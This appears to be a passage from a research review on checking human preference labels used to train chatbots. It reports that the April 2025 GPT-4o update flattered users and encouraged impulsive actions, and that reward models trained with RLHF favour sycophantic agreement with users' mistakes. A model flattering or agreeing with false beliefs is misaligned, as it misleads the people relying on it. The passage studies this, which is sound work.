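- 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.19 for one of each

If everyone had the same target, the last figure would be 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The shortfall creates a second factor, as it does for the cartels that Parisi and colleagues studied. A checker can then sort the annotators into two groups and work out that the groups' targets coincide in 70% of comparisons. But two explanations fit the same labels:

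| | The 60 annotators | The 40 annotators |
|---|---|---|
| First explanation | Judge quality, accuracy 80% | Follow a cue, accuracy 66% |
| Second explanation | Follow a cue, accuracy 62% | Judge quality, accuracy 90% |

The checker could trust the larger group, which would be correct here but wrong if most annotators followed tone. Trusting the more consistent group would be wrong here, because a superficial cue is often easier to apply consistently than a judgement of quality. Weighting votes by the leading factor would also favour the tone group, since each member would get about one and a half times the weight of a careful annotator.

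The second factor appears only if annotators differ in how much they rely on the cue. Most people probably respond to both quality and tone. Suppose every annotator picks the better response 95% of the time when it is also the more confident one, but only 40% of the time when it is the less confident one. All pairs of annotators then agree equally often, so a rank-one model fits the agreement matrix perfectly.

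This crowd does leave a different pattern. Its labels are nearly unanimous on 70% of comparisons and split roughly 60–40 on the rest. A checker would naturally interpret that as a mixture of easy and hard comparisons. Assuming that people are usually right on the hard ones too, the checker would estimate an accuracy of 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 84.5%. But the majority is usually wrong on the hard comparisons, so the true accuracy is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 78.5%.

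### What an outside observation adds

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reliability Scoring*, asked what else a checker would need. In their setup, a source reports a list of values that may be false, and the checker never sees the true ones. They say the problem has no solution without further knowledge, so they give the checker an outside observation for each item. This observation has to depend on the true value, but it can be noisy, and the checker doesn't need to know how the two are related. For example, an insurer checking reported diagnoses might use the results of a cheap blood test.

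Some tasks remain impossible even with this help. In the proofs, the checker has unlimited data, meaning it knows exactly how often each report occurs with each observation.

The first impossibility is a version of the reversal symmetry. Suppose the blood test is usually positive for sick patients, and a hospital swaps "sick" and "healthy" in every report. The combined pattern of reports and test results is the same as if the reports were true and the test were usually positive for healthy patients. A checker who doesn't know what a positive result means can't tell the two cases apart, so no score can always rank true data above relabelled data.

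The second concerns observations that carry too little information. If the test gives the same mix of results for sick and healthy patients, no score can detect when a source has confused the two. With three or more possible values, detection can also fail if blending the mixes of results for some values reproduces the mix for another.

No score can always rank datasets by their number of errors, even if most reports of every value are correct. Chen and colleagues prove this with two situations that look identical to the checker. There are three possible values, which for chatbot feedback could be A, B and a tie. In one situation, the first dataset is 80% correct and the second is 70% correct. In the other, they are 59.2% and 59.6% correct. Any score that ranks the datasets correctly in one situation must rank them wrongly in the other.

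Their solution for the remaining cases is the Gram determinant score, which measures how differently the observations are distributed for different reported values. For labels of "left" and "right", the checker looks at all pairs of comparisons and computes G(left, right), the share in which the first has the label "left", the second has the label "right", and the outside observation is the same for both. G(left, left) and G(right, right) follow the same pattern. Then

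score = G(left, left) × G(right, right) − G(left, right)².

If the labels are random, the observations have the same distribution behind "left" as behind "right", and the score is zero. In general, the score is a product of two parts:

score = (informativeness of the observation) × (determinant of Q)²,

where Q is the table showing how often each true value occurs with each reported value. The observation affects every dataset's score by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ranking. Chen and colleagues prove that this score is essentially the only one with that property.

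Suppose the left and right responses are equally likely to be better, labels are wrong at rate δ, and the observation favours the better response with probability q. The score is then (2q − 1)² × (1 − 2δ)² / 16. Error rates of 10% and 90% give the same score because of the reversal symmetry.

This score can distinguish between the two crowds described at the start of this section. Suppose the responses being compared are computer code, and an automatic test favours the better one 75% of the time. The crowd that judges quality has an error rate of 10% and scores 0.0100, while the crowd that judges tone has an error rate of 34% and scores 0.0016. A test with 75% accuracy is enough because its mistakes are unrelated to tone.

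If the observation also depends on tone, the ranking reverses. Suppose the developer replaces the code test with an AI judge that picks the more confident response 75% of the time:

| Outside observation | Crowd judging quality | Crowd judging tone |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the better response 75% of the time | 0.0100 | 0.0016 |
| Favours the more confident response 75% of the time | 0.0016 | 0.0100 |

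The method therefore needs its own form of conditional independence, in which the observation and the reports are independent once the true value is fixed. Cai and Li's test has a similar weakness when the stronger model also writes longer or more confident answers.

The guarantees are also narrower than the example suggests. Chen and colleagues prove that true data outscore false data if the observation is informative enough. They also prove that extra random noise lowers the score if, in addition, the correct report is the most common one for each true value. For two equally common labels, they guarantee that the dataset with fewer errors scores higher only if both datasets have error rates below 1 in 256 and one has less than a quarter as many errors as the other.

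The score did better than this in experiments. In simulated data with 4,000 items and five possible values, it fell steadily as Chen and colleagues corrupted up to half the reports in six ways. It also fell as they corrupted the labels of 10,000 photographs. In that test, the outside observation was a neural network's numerical summary of each image.

Chen and colleagues then tried it on US employment figures from 2005 to 2023, using changes in payroll tax deposits as the observation. The first monthly revision scored about seven times as high as the initial release, and the final figures scored higher still. They warn that officials may have used tax records to adjust the employment figures, which would break the independence assumption. Standard measures of association, such as mutual information, performed about the same.

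### Evidence that people share errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested the effect of a confident tone directly. They gave chatbots hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers then marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table shows how far the crowd's rate of factual errors fell below the researchers' rate, leaving out answers in which the chatbot refused to help:

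| Style of answer | Shortfall in factual errors found |
|---|---|
| Cautious | 5.3 percentage points |
| No special instruction | 16.2 percentage points |
| Assertive | 22.3 percentage points |

Other annotators rated the answers' overall quality, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with assertiveness. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that this figure alone doesn't prove a bias, because better answers may also be more assertive. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is stronger evidence, although the researchers knew what they were testing.

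Ordinary quality control would not have caught the problem. In a companion experiment with a similar design, Hosking and colleagues occasionally showed an answer to a different prompt as an attention check. Annotators rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time. Their chance-corrected agreement on factual errors was 0.64, which the paper describes as good. But they also marked the mismatched answers as factually wrong more often, even though an answer's factual accuracy doesn't depend on the prompt. A bad overall impression seems to have influenced their judgement of the facts.

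The chatbots in that study date from 2023, but the concern persists. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common sources of error in preference data. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* reports that reward models often give too much weight to length or agreement with the user and too little to factual correctness. It attributes much of this to annotators' limited knowledge, resources and judgement.

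Some shared biases do show up in the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues found in two datasets that annotators' inconsistencies leaned in a particular direction instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. But this filter removes only people who contradict themselves, so it misses someone who always prefers the confident answer.

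A mild preference shared by annotators can have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the case where a user states a false belief and annotators tend to prefer responses that agree with it. In the paper's idealised model, training multiplies a response's original probability by e^(β × reward), where β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

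Suppose annotators prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one 60% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, this gives agreement a reward advantage of log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. If the chatbot originally agreed with the user half the time, training with β = 5 multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5⁵ = 7.6, so the chatbot then agrees 88% of the time. Yet the 60–40 split in the labels would look like ordinary disagreement between annotators.

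Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor responses that agree with a user's mistake. They added a user's mistaken belief to each question, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had a higher average reward. When the researchers had a chatbot write several responses and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement with users' mistakes became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The experiment shows that the bias exists in trained reward models, but not how much of it came from the original annotators, whom it didn't measure.

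Shapira and colleagues also suggest, but haven't tested, that the bias may be worse when the person who wrote the prompt labels the responses, because that person is more likely to hold the mistaken belief. If so, feedback from ordinary users would be especially prone to shared error.

The best-known case involved user ratings rather than comparisons. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and adds that user feedback can favour agreeable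 answers.

Before the release, OpenAI also tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, side-by-side preferences and use of the product. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive results from users. A check for careless users would not have helped, because the users may have been reporting exactly what they liked. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so it doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed compared with the other changes.

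### Labels that answer a different question

Annotators can also follow their instructions and still produce labels that mislead a developer. PKU-SafeRLHF is a public dataset that developers use to train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Its annotators marked which of two responses was safer. If both responses help with a crime, one is still labeled "chosen".

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, had an AI model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether each response in PKU-SafeRLHF was safe. They did the same for HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which, they say, labels reflect helpfulness more than safety:

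| | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of responses | 43,452 | 49,388 |
| Chosen response is unsafe | 82.2% | 6.6% |
| Rejected response is safe | 2.1% | 87.2% |
| Chosen is safe and rejected is unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |

In one HH-RLHF example, a user asks for a US senator's home address. The rejected response politely refuses, while the chosen one says "Sure, what's your question?" A developer who assumes "rejected" means "unsafe" would train the chatbot not to refuse.

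When both responses in a PKU-SafeRLHF pair are harmful, the safety label can still correctly identify the less harmful one. Training on that label teaches the chatbot to prefer the milder of two harmful answers, which is different from teaching it to refuse. Kumar and colleagues call the dataset's safety labels "effectively inverted", which is too strong as a general description.

The percentages also depend on the AI judge's accuracy. In a separate test on 200 chatbot responses, the judge agreed with human annotators 93% of the time, and 13 of its 14 disagreements were harmful responses that it had labeled safe. If it made the same kind of mistake on the two datasets, the true share of unsafe chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF would be higher, and the true share of safe rejected responses in HH-RLHF would be lower.

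Measuring agreement would not have revealed the problem in either dataset, because annotators who all understood the instructions would agree on which response was safer or more helpful. A developer could find the mismatch by comparing the annotators' instructions with the intended use of the labels, without reading any prompts. But identifying which pairs to remove requires reading the responses.

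## When does unusual labelling reflect a real difference of opinion?

Label-only checks can also make the opposite mistake and flag honest people whose labels differ from everyone else's. Suppose 80% of annotators like detailed responses and the other 20% like short ones. Each person picks the response that suits their taste 90% of the time. On half the comparisons the same response suits both tastes, and on the other half the two groups favour opposite responses.

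The Dawid–Skene model allows only one true label per comparison, and with a majority this large it will settle on the majority's taste. It then gives the eight an accuracy of 90% and each of the other two an accuracy of

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%,

which is what a random clicker would get. Their labels then carry no weight, even on the comparisons where everyone wants the same thing. If the groups disagreed on every comparison, the minority's accuracy would fall to 10%, and the model would count each of their votes for A as evidence for B.

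The two members of the minority can be distinguished from random clickers because they agree with each other 82% of the time, while two random clickers agree 50% of the time. A checker who only compares each person with the majority will miss this difference.

### How much disagreement is carelessness?

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues counted a pair of responses as divisive if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one had a strong preference. By that definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divisive, which helps explain the low kappas for both datasets. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

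To find out why, the researchers read 100 divisive pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of cause. Three of them then independently categorised 50 more pairs from each. One pair could have several causes, and these were the most common:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
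| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

None of the ten categories is annotator carelessness. The closest category is errors in a response, such as invented facts, which some annotators may miss and others may consider minor.

The study shows that most divisive pairs gave annotators something to disagree about, but it doesn't show how many of the labels came from annotators who were careful enough to notice it. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a reader can find a sensible reason for a split even when one annotator clicked at random.

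The majority label hides these splits from a reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2 scores merged across annotators. Its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on pairs where people agreed on a winner and still differed by 1.22 points on divisive pairs, compared with 0.86 where most people had called a tie.

Some disagreement comes from the way a developer asks the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students label 720 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset, with two students on each pair. The students rated each response from 1 to 5 in one task and chose between the two in another. Agreement was similar in both formats, with weighted kappas of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for choices, but the students disagreed about different items. The size of the disagreement on an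 item in one format correlated only 0.2 with its size in the other.

The students also disagreed with themselves. The preference implied by a student's ratings exactly matched that student's direct choice 60% of the time, barely more often than two different students' direct choices matched each other (59%). Ties account for many of the mismatches. The preferences were reversed in 12% of cases for the same student and 19% for two different students.

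Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous in every format. But with only two people per item, the correlation between formats would be low even if some items were always more divisive. Suppose people disagree 60% of the time on half the items and 20% of the time on the rest, whatever the format. Disagreement between two people on an item in one format would then have a correlation of only 0.17 with disagreement on it in the other. The comparison of students with themselves is better evidence that the format matters.

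### Preferences and improvised answers

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should ask whether a label expresses a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. They searched PRISM, in which people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100, for cases where someone had scored the same response to the same prompt twice. In 44 cases the two scores differed by at least 15 points, and the researchers sorted these into four types:

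| Type | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude (no preference to report) | 25 | Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello" | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference (made up on the spot) | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Ask a better question, interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact (a fault in the task or its execution) | 4 | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | Fix the task or screen annotators |
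| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement | Use for training |

A label-only checker could find these 44 cases but couldn't sort them, because the researchers sorted them by reading the content. One person gave scores of 100 and 50 to a polite reply to a thank-you message, and the researchers called this a non-attitude because the exchange offers nothing to have a preference about. They classified the same two scores for another response as a constructed preference. In that case, the user had asked for a story about chicken and dumplings and received advice on writing a cookbook, which a reader could see as either helpful or off the point. The researchers acknowledge that other people might classify borderline cases differently.

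### Who rates harm inconsistently?

The second dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people in the United States each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues first compared ratings within three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. However, the group's average rating also fell from 80 to 65 between those two versions, so people may have seen a difference in meaning that the researchers missed.

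For the main analysis, they sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and gave each person a score for each theme:

inconsistency = (variance of the person's ratings within the theme) / (variance expected if the same number of that person's ratings were chosen at random).

A score well below 1 means the person rates prompts on the same theme alike, while a score near 1 means the theme makes no difference. The measure depends on the prompts' content, because three AI models read them to assign the themes.

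In these data, people who rated less consistently tended to give lower harm ratings. The correlation between people's average inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65, and the more consistent half of the group rated prompts 13.2 points higher than the other half.

The formula also penalises some careful annotators. One annotator might judge by topic, giving 90 to every prompt about weapons and 10 to every prompt about office pay. Another might judge by severity, giving 90 to dangerous requests and 10 to mild ones on either topic. Both apply a clear rule consistently, but the first gets an inconsistency of 0 and the second gets about 1, the same as someone answering at random. If 70% of the prompts are about weapons and half the prompts on each topic are mild, the first annotator's average rating is 66 and the second's is 50. Some of the negative correlation could therefore reflect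 two ways of judging harm rather than differences in reliability.

### What a flipped verdict shows

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent annotators change the outcome. They repeatedly drew five annotators at random and called a prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. They compared the verdicts of groups drawn from all annotators with those of groups drawn from only the more consistent half or only the less consistent half.

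The paper's headline figure of 18.6% flipped verdicts appears to combine two tests. Its appendix reports that, across 150 prompts, 17 verdicts changed with only the consistent half and 11 with only the inconsistent half, which together make 28, or 18.7%. The effect of filtering alone therefore seems to be closer to 11.3%, or 17 verdicts. Borderline prompts also flip more easily than ordinary ones, so the share would probably be lower in a typical dataset.

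Either figure is large enough to matter, but neither shows that filtering improved the verdicts. If the consistent annotators are better judges of harm, the full group was too permissive on some prompts. If they are reacting to alarming topics regardless of what the user asked, filtering would teach a chatbot to refuse harmless requests. The ratings fit both explanations, so choosing between them requires an outside standard, such as experts' assessments of what each request could lead to. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering by consistency produces a better reward model.

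They also checked whether a developer could predict who would be inconsistent. Age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency scores. In their model, differences between themes accounted for about half of the variance that these traits left unexplained, and differences between annotators for only about 11%. Inconsistency in these data therefore depends more on the theme than on the annotator. Removing inconsistent annotators can discard consistent labels on other themes, because someone who wavers on privacy may have firm views on self-harm.

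### Dissenters removed as spammers

Testing a filter directly requires data in which someone has already identified the spammers by other means. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (*Balancing Quality and Variation*, 2025) considered 22 datasets and found only two suitable. One contains safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations by 123 people, including 19 spammers. The other is a survey of 207 online workers about their experiences, including 40 spammers. The original researchers had identified the spammers from a mixture of attention checks, other records and the answers themselves, so some identifications may be wrong.

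Fleisig and colleagues ranked people with three label-only methods and removed those with the lowest scores. The first method was each person's average kappa with everyone else. The second, CrowdTruth, also measures agreement but allows for ambiguous items. The third, MACE, is related to Dawid–Skene and estimates how often each person gives the true answer instead of following a habit.

A filter separates spammers from honest annotators more accurately than no filter only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers. On the workers' survey, every method removed at least as many honest people as spammers at every cut-off. On the safety ratings, kappa and MACE removed more spammers than honest people only when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and they did best at 2–4%, or two to five people. As the filters removed more people, the average ratings moved further from those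 of the honest annotators, and the range of opinion usually narrowed. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing less than 5% of annotators.

The filters did badly partly because they are designed on the assumption that spammers are erratic. Most of the real spammers gave answers that looked like anyone else's, and those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. When people's honest opinions vary, someone who always gives the most popular answer agrees with others quite often, so an agreement filter keeps that person and removes a dissenter. In simulations, kappa and CrowdTruth failed to catch such spammers on either dataset. In chatbot comparisons, shuffling the order of the two responses reduces this problem.

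### Models with more than one truth

A model can also give each group of annotators its own true labels, as *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) does by modifying MACE. In this model, an annotator either gives their group's true label or falls back on a personal habit, and the model estimates how often each annotator does each. It therefore rates minority annotators as less reliable when they disagree with their own group, but not when they disagree with the majority.

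Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 annotators, 20% of them in a minority group, with five labels per item. As the groups disagreed on more items, plain voting, Dawid–Skene and MACE recovered fewer of the minority's opinions, while NUTMEG recovered most opinions in both groups. NUTMEG's estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

Small minorities need far more labels. In a second simulation the groups disagreed on 20% of items, so copying the majority's opinions would already be right about the minority 80% of the time. With a minority of 30%, NUTMEG reached 92% accuracy on the minority's opinions with five labels per item. With a minority of 10%, it would have needed more than 15. The main obstacle is that many items have no label from the minority at all:

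| Size of minority | Labels per item | Items with no minority label |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 | 17% |
| 20% | 4, as in MultiPref | 41% |
| 10% | 5 | 59% |
| 10% | 15 | 21% |

These figures assume that the developer assigns annotators at random. A developer who knows which annotators are in the minority can instead assign enough of them to each item.

NUTMEG needs each annotator's group as input. In a test on real data, Ivey and colleagues grouped annotators by age, race, gender and education. Models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's politeness ratings better than models trained on majority-vote labels, but the difference was not significant for offensiveness ratings.

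Demographic groups may be too coarse to capture most differences of opinion. In Li and colleagues' harm ratings, demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variance, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included. A person's own past ratings were more informative. Given 100 of someone's ratings, GPT-4.1 predicted that person's other 50 with an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 points when given the group's average ratings instead. Part of this gain may come from detecting that some people give high numbers to everything, but random answers would have produced no gain. The method is content-aware, since GPT-4.1 read every prompt.

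Estimating personal rankings doesn't require known groups. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *From Social to Individuals*, extend their earlier model of personal taste, which adds individual departures to a common ranking. They object that confusion matrices effectively treat a dissenter as someone who sometimes follows the common ranking and sometimes reverses it, when the person may have a different ranking. In film ratings grouped by occupation, they found that farmers, tradespeople and artists departed furthest from the common taste. Extending such rankings to films that nobody has compared requires descriptions of the films, which for chatbot responses would mean using the content.

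### How many labels separate a minority from noise?

If nobody knows the groups in advance, a checker can look for people who agree with each other more than their accuracy scores predict. The table uses the example from the start of this section and varies how much the groups disagree. The last column gives the number of shared comparisons at which the actual and predicted agreement rates are about four standard errors apart.

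| Comparisons on which the groups disagree | Accuracy the model gives a minority annotator | Expected agreement between two such people | Actual agreement | Shared comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 82% | 31 |
| 20% | 74% | 62% | 82% | 72 |
| 10% | 82% | 70% | 82% | 213 |

The average pair of annotators in MultiPref shares two or three comparisons. Even with enough overlap, a checker who searched all 25,651 pairs at this standard would find hundreds of false matches. Pooling comparisons across a group helps if something other than the labels suggests who belongs in it. For example, ten people who had all said they prefer short answers would form 45 pairs, with about 110 shared comparisons in total. High agreement within a small group still doesn't prove sincerity, since people who copy one another also agree.

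Repeating comparisons takes fewer labels and doesn't depend on what anyone else thinks. Suppose the developer in the example repeats 20 comparisons and keeps everyone with six reversals or fewer. That rule would keep about 95% of the annotators in either group and only 6% of random clickers.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a similar number, at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, and suggest making repeats 5–8% of the work. MultiPref annotators average 184 labels each, so 5% would give only nine repeats, and the developer would need to raise the share to about 11% to reach 20.

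The repeat test can be unfair to annotators who are torn between two good responses, because they may reverse their choices as often as someone who isn't reading. A developer can reduce this risk by repeating comparisons where earlier annotators found one response clearly better. Dissenters can still pass, since the test compares their answers only with their own first answers.

Two annotators who interpret "helpful" differently can both pass a consistency check, because each applies their own meaning consistently. If their values differ, the developer might want a chatbot that can serve both. If they only understood the word differently, clearer instructions would remove the disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators to find out which it is.

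## How does checking labels alone compare with reading the responses?

Checking labels alone can show that an annotator disagrees with everyone else, but not who is right. Reading the responses addresses that question directly, but the result depends on how well the reader can judge them.

### How content-aware checks work

In the simplest check, an AI judge scores both responses. If the response the annotator rejected scores higher, the checker treats the label as suspect and either removes the comparison from the training data or flips its label.

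A committee of reward models can check a label by voting on it. Each model scores both responses and votes against the label if the rejected one scores higher. The checker can act on a label when more than half the models vote against it, or only when all of them do. Because the models learned from other datasets, their scores can contradict a label even when all the annotators agree on it.

A margin rule instead trains a reward model on the labels under inspection. For each comparison, the checker computes

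gap = reward of the chosen response − reward of the rejected response

and treats the labels with the smallest gaps, perhaps the bottom 20%, as suspect. The Bradley–Terry training loss on a label is log(1 + e^−gap), which is 0.13 for a gap of 2 and 2.13 for a gap of −2. Picking the labels with the highest loss therefore gives the same list. The rule works because the model learns patterns that hold across many comparisons, and careless labels break them. But the model learns those patterns only from the annotators. If they all favour confident answers, it will favour them too, and the rule will flag the few labels on which somebody preferred the accurate answer.

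### What cleaning does to the trained chatbot

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. The AI judge was GPT-4o, the committee had six reward models, and the margin rule averaged the gaps from eight models. Other methods ignored the labels and kept, for example, only the most complex prompts. After each kind of cleaning, they trained Llama-3-8B with Direct Preference Optimization and had a separate reward model score its answers. These are the average scores for nine of the methods:

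| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| AI judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| AI judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Margin rule, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Margin rule, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Committee majority, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee majority, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
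| Whole committee, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Whole committee, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Keep the most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Cleaning often did harm, and only 22 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset scored higher than no cleaning. Removing the comparisons that a committee majority rejected was the only method that helped on all four datasets. It also raised the score in 30 of 32 tests with eight training algorithms and in 15 of 20 tests with five base models. GPT-4o rated Llama chatbots trained on this cleaned data as good as or better than ones trained on the original data 65% to 77% of the time. Those figures include ties, so a figure above 50% doesn't by itself show that cleaning helped.

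Removing suspect comparisons worked better than flipping their labels in 16 of 20 head-to-head tests. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 comparisons that the committee had rejected. Many of the prompts were greetings or vague questions, and neither response was very good. Flipping the label doesn't help in those cases, and some of the rejected labels were already correct.

Part of the benefit of cleaning comes from discarding poor material rather than from correcting annotators' errors. Keeping only complex prompts raised the score on three of the four datasets without examining any labels, though the gain on HelpSteer2 was only 0.01. PKU-SafeRLHF gained the most from committee cleaning, yet *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that only 1.44% of its labels are noisy.

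It is less clear why the committee did better than the single judge. Yeh and Li suggest that the committee removes more pairs of equally harmful responses because its votes split on them. But if every model chose at random on such a pair, the committee would remove fewer, because four or more of its six models would reject the label 34% of the time, compared with 50% for a single judge. Yeh and Li also acknowledge that, without an answer key, they cannot tell how many bad labels each method found or how many good ones it threw away.

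### What a second reading found

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) examined HH-RLHF more closely in an earlier study, *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, by checking every label against eight reward models. No model agreed with the label in 7.1% of comparisons, and only one to three agreed in another 18.7%. Together, these two groups made up 39% of the harmlessness comparisons and 21% of the helpfulness comparisons.

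Three people then reread 160 of the comparisons, and could answer that both responses were good or both were bad. The researchers identified six sources of unreliability:

- plain mistakes by the original annotator
- questions that depend on personal taste, such as where to travel
- different criteria, such as whether a direct answer is better than a follow-up question
- different thresholds for the same criterion
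- harmful suggestions in both responses
- false or irrelevant content in both responses

Flipping a label can fix only plain mistakes. These made up 64% of the cases in which all eight models and most of the rereaders disagreed with the original label. Even if the rereaders had disagreed with every label that the models unanimously disagreed with, plain mistakes would make up about 4.6% of the dataset, far below the headline figure of more than 25%.

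Yeh and colleagues treated each group differently based on these findings. They flipped labels that no model supported, removed harmlessness comparisons with low agreement, and kept everything else. With GPT-4o as the judge, a chatbot trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time on 100 prompts against one trained on the original data. Accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but each model appears to have had its own test set, so the cleaned test set may have been easier.

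The 2025 results support flipping a label on HH-RLHF when the whole committee rejects it, since flipping scored 6.84 and removal scored 6.28. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the same rule halved the score, so a developer would need to read a sample of the rejected comparisons before deciding to flip any.

### Who is wrong when a judge and a person disagree?

Suppose annotators are wrong at rate *e*, the judge is right at rate *a*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree on a choice between two responses, the odds that the person made the mistake are

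e / (1 − e) × a / (1 − a).

If an annotator is wrong 20% of the time and a judge is right 80% of the time, each is equally likely to be wrong when they disagree. If the annotator is wrong only 10% of the time, the annotator is at fault in 31% of disagreements with the same judge. With a judge that is right 95% of the time, that share rises to 68%.

In one set of real data, the share ran from 28% to 62%. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had four language models relabel texts for factual consistency, meaning whether a source supports a statement. Two of the researchers then re-examined every disagreement without seeing either label:

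| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Share of disagreements that were label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| Fact checking | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

When the models were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the disagreements were label errors. But the researchers reread only disagreements, so they would have missed any mistake the models shared with the original annotators. Questions about factual consistency also have a right answer more often than questions about which of two chatbot responses is better.

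Judges have improved since then, though not equally on all material. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 judges, including OpenAI's GPT-6 and JEV, a cheap service that returns a verdict with probabilities but no explanation. JEV came within three points of GPT-6 on questions that the text alone can settle, but trailed it by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles. On prose with no reference answer, every AI judge in the test was close to chance and still confident. Much chatbot feedback is about that kind of writing.

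### The judges' own biases

An AI judge can respond to the same superficial cues as a careless annotator. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, wrote answers in a terse style and an elaborate one, whose added phrases carried no information. When the answers were equally good, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborate one every time. This bias was strong in several cheap judges and close to zero in the most capable ones, such as Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus still favoured whichever answer came first, enough to pick it about 80% of the time when the two were equally good. Showing each pair in both orders cancels this position bias but doesn't correct the bias towards elaborate answers.

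The judge's verdicts alone can't separate quality from style, which is the same problem that shared cues cause, now at the level of the judge. If a judge's log-odds depend on quality plus a bonus *c* for elaborate answers, then raising the estimated quality of every elaborate answer by some amount and lowering *c* by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. When Xu and colleagues collected 26 times as many verdicts, they gained no information about *c*.

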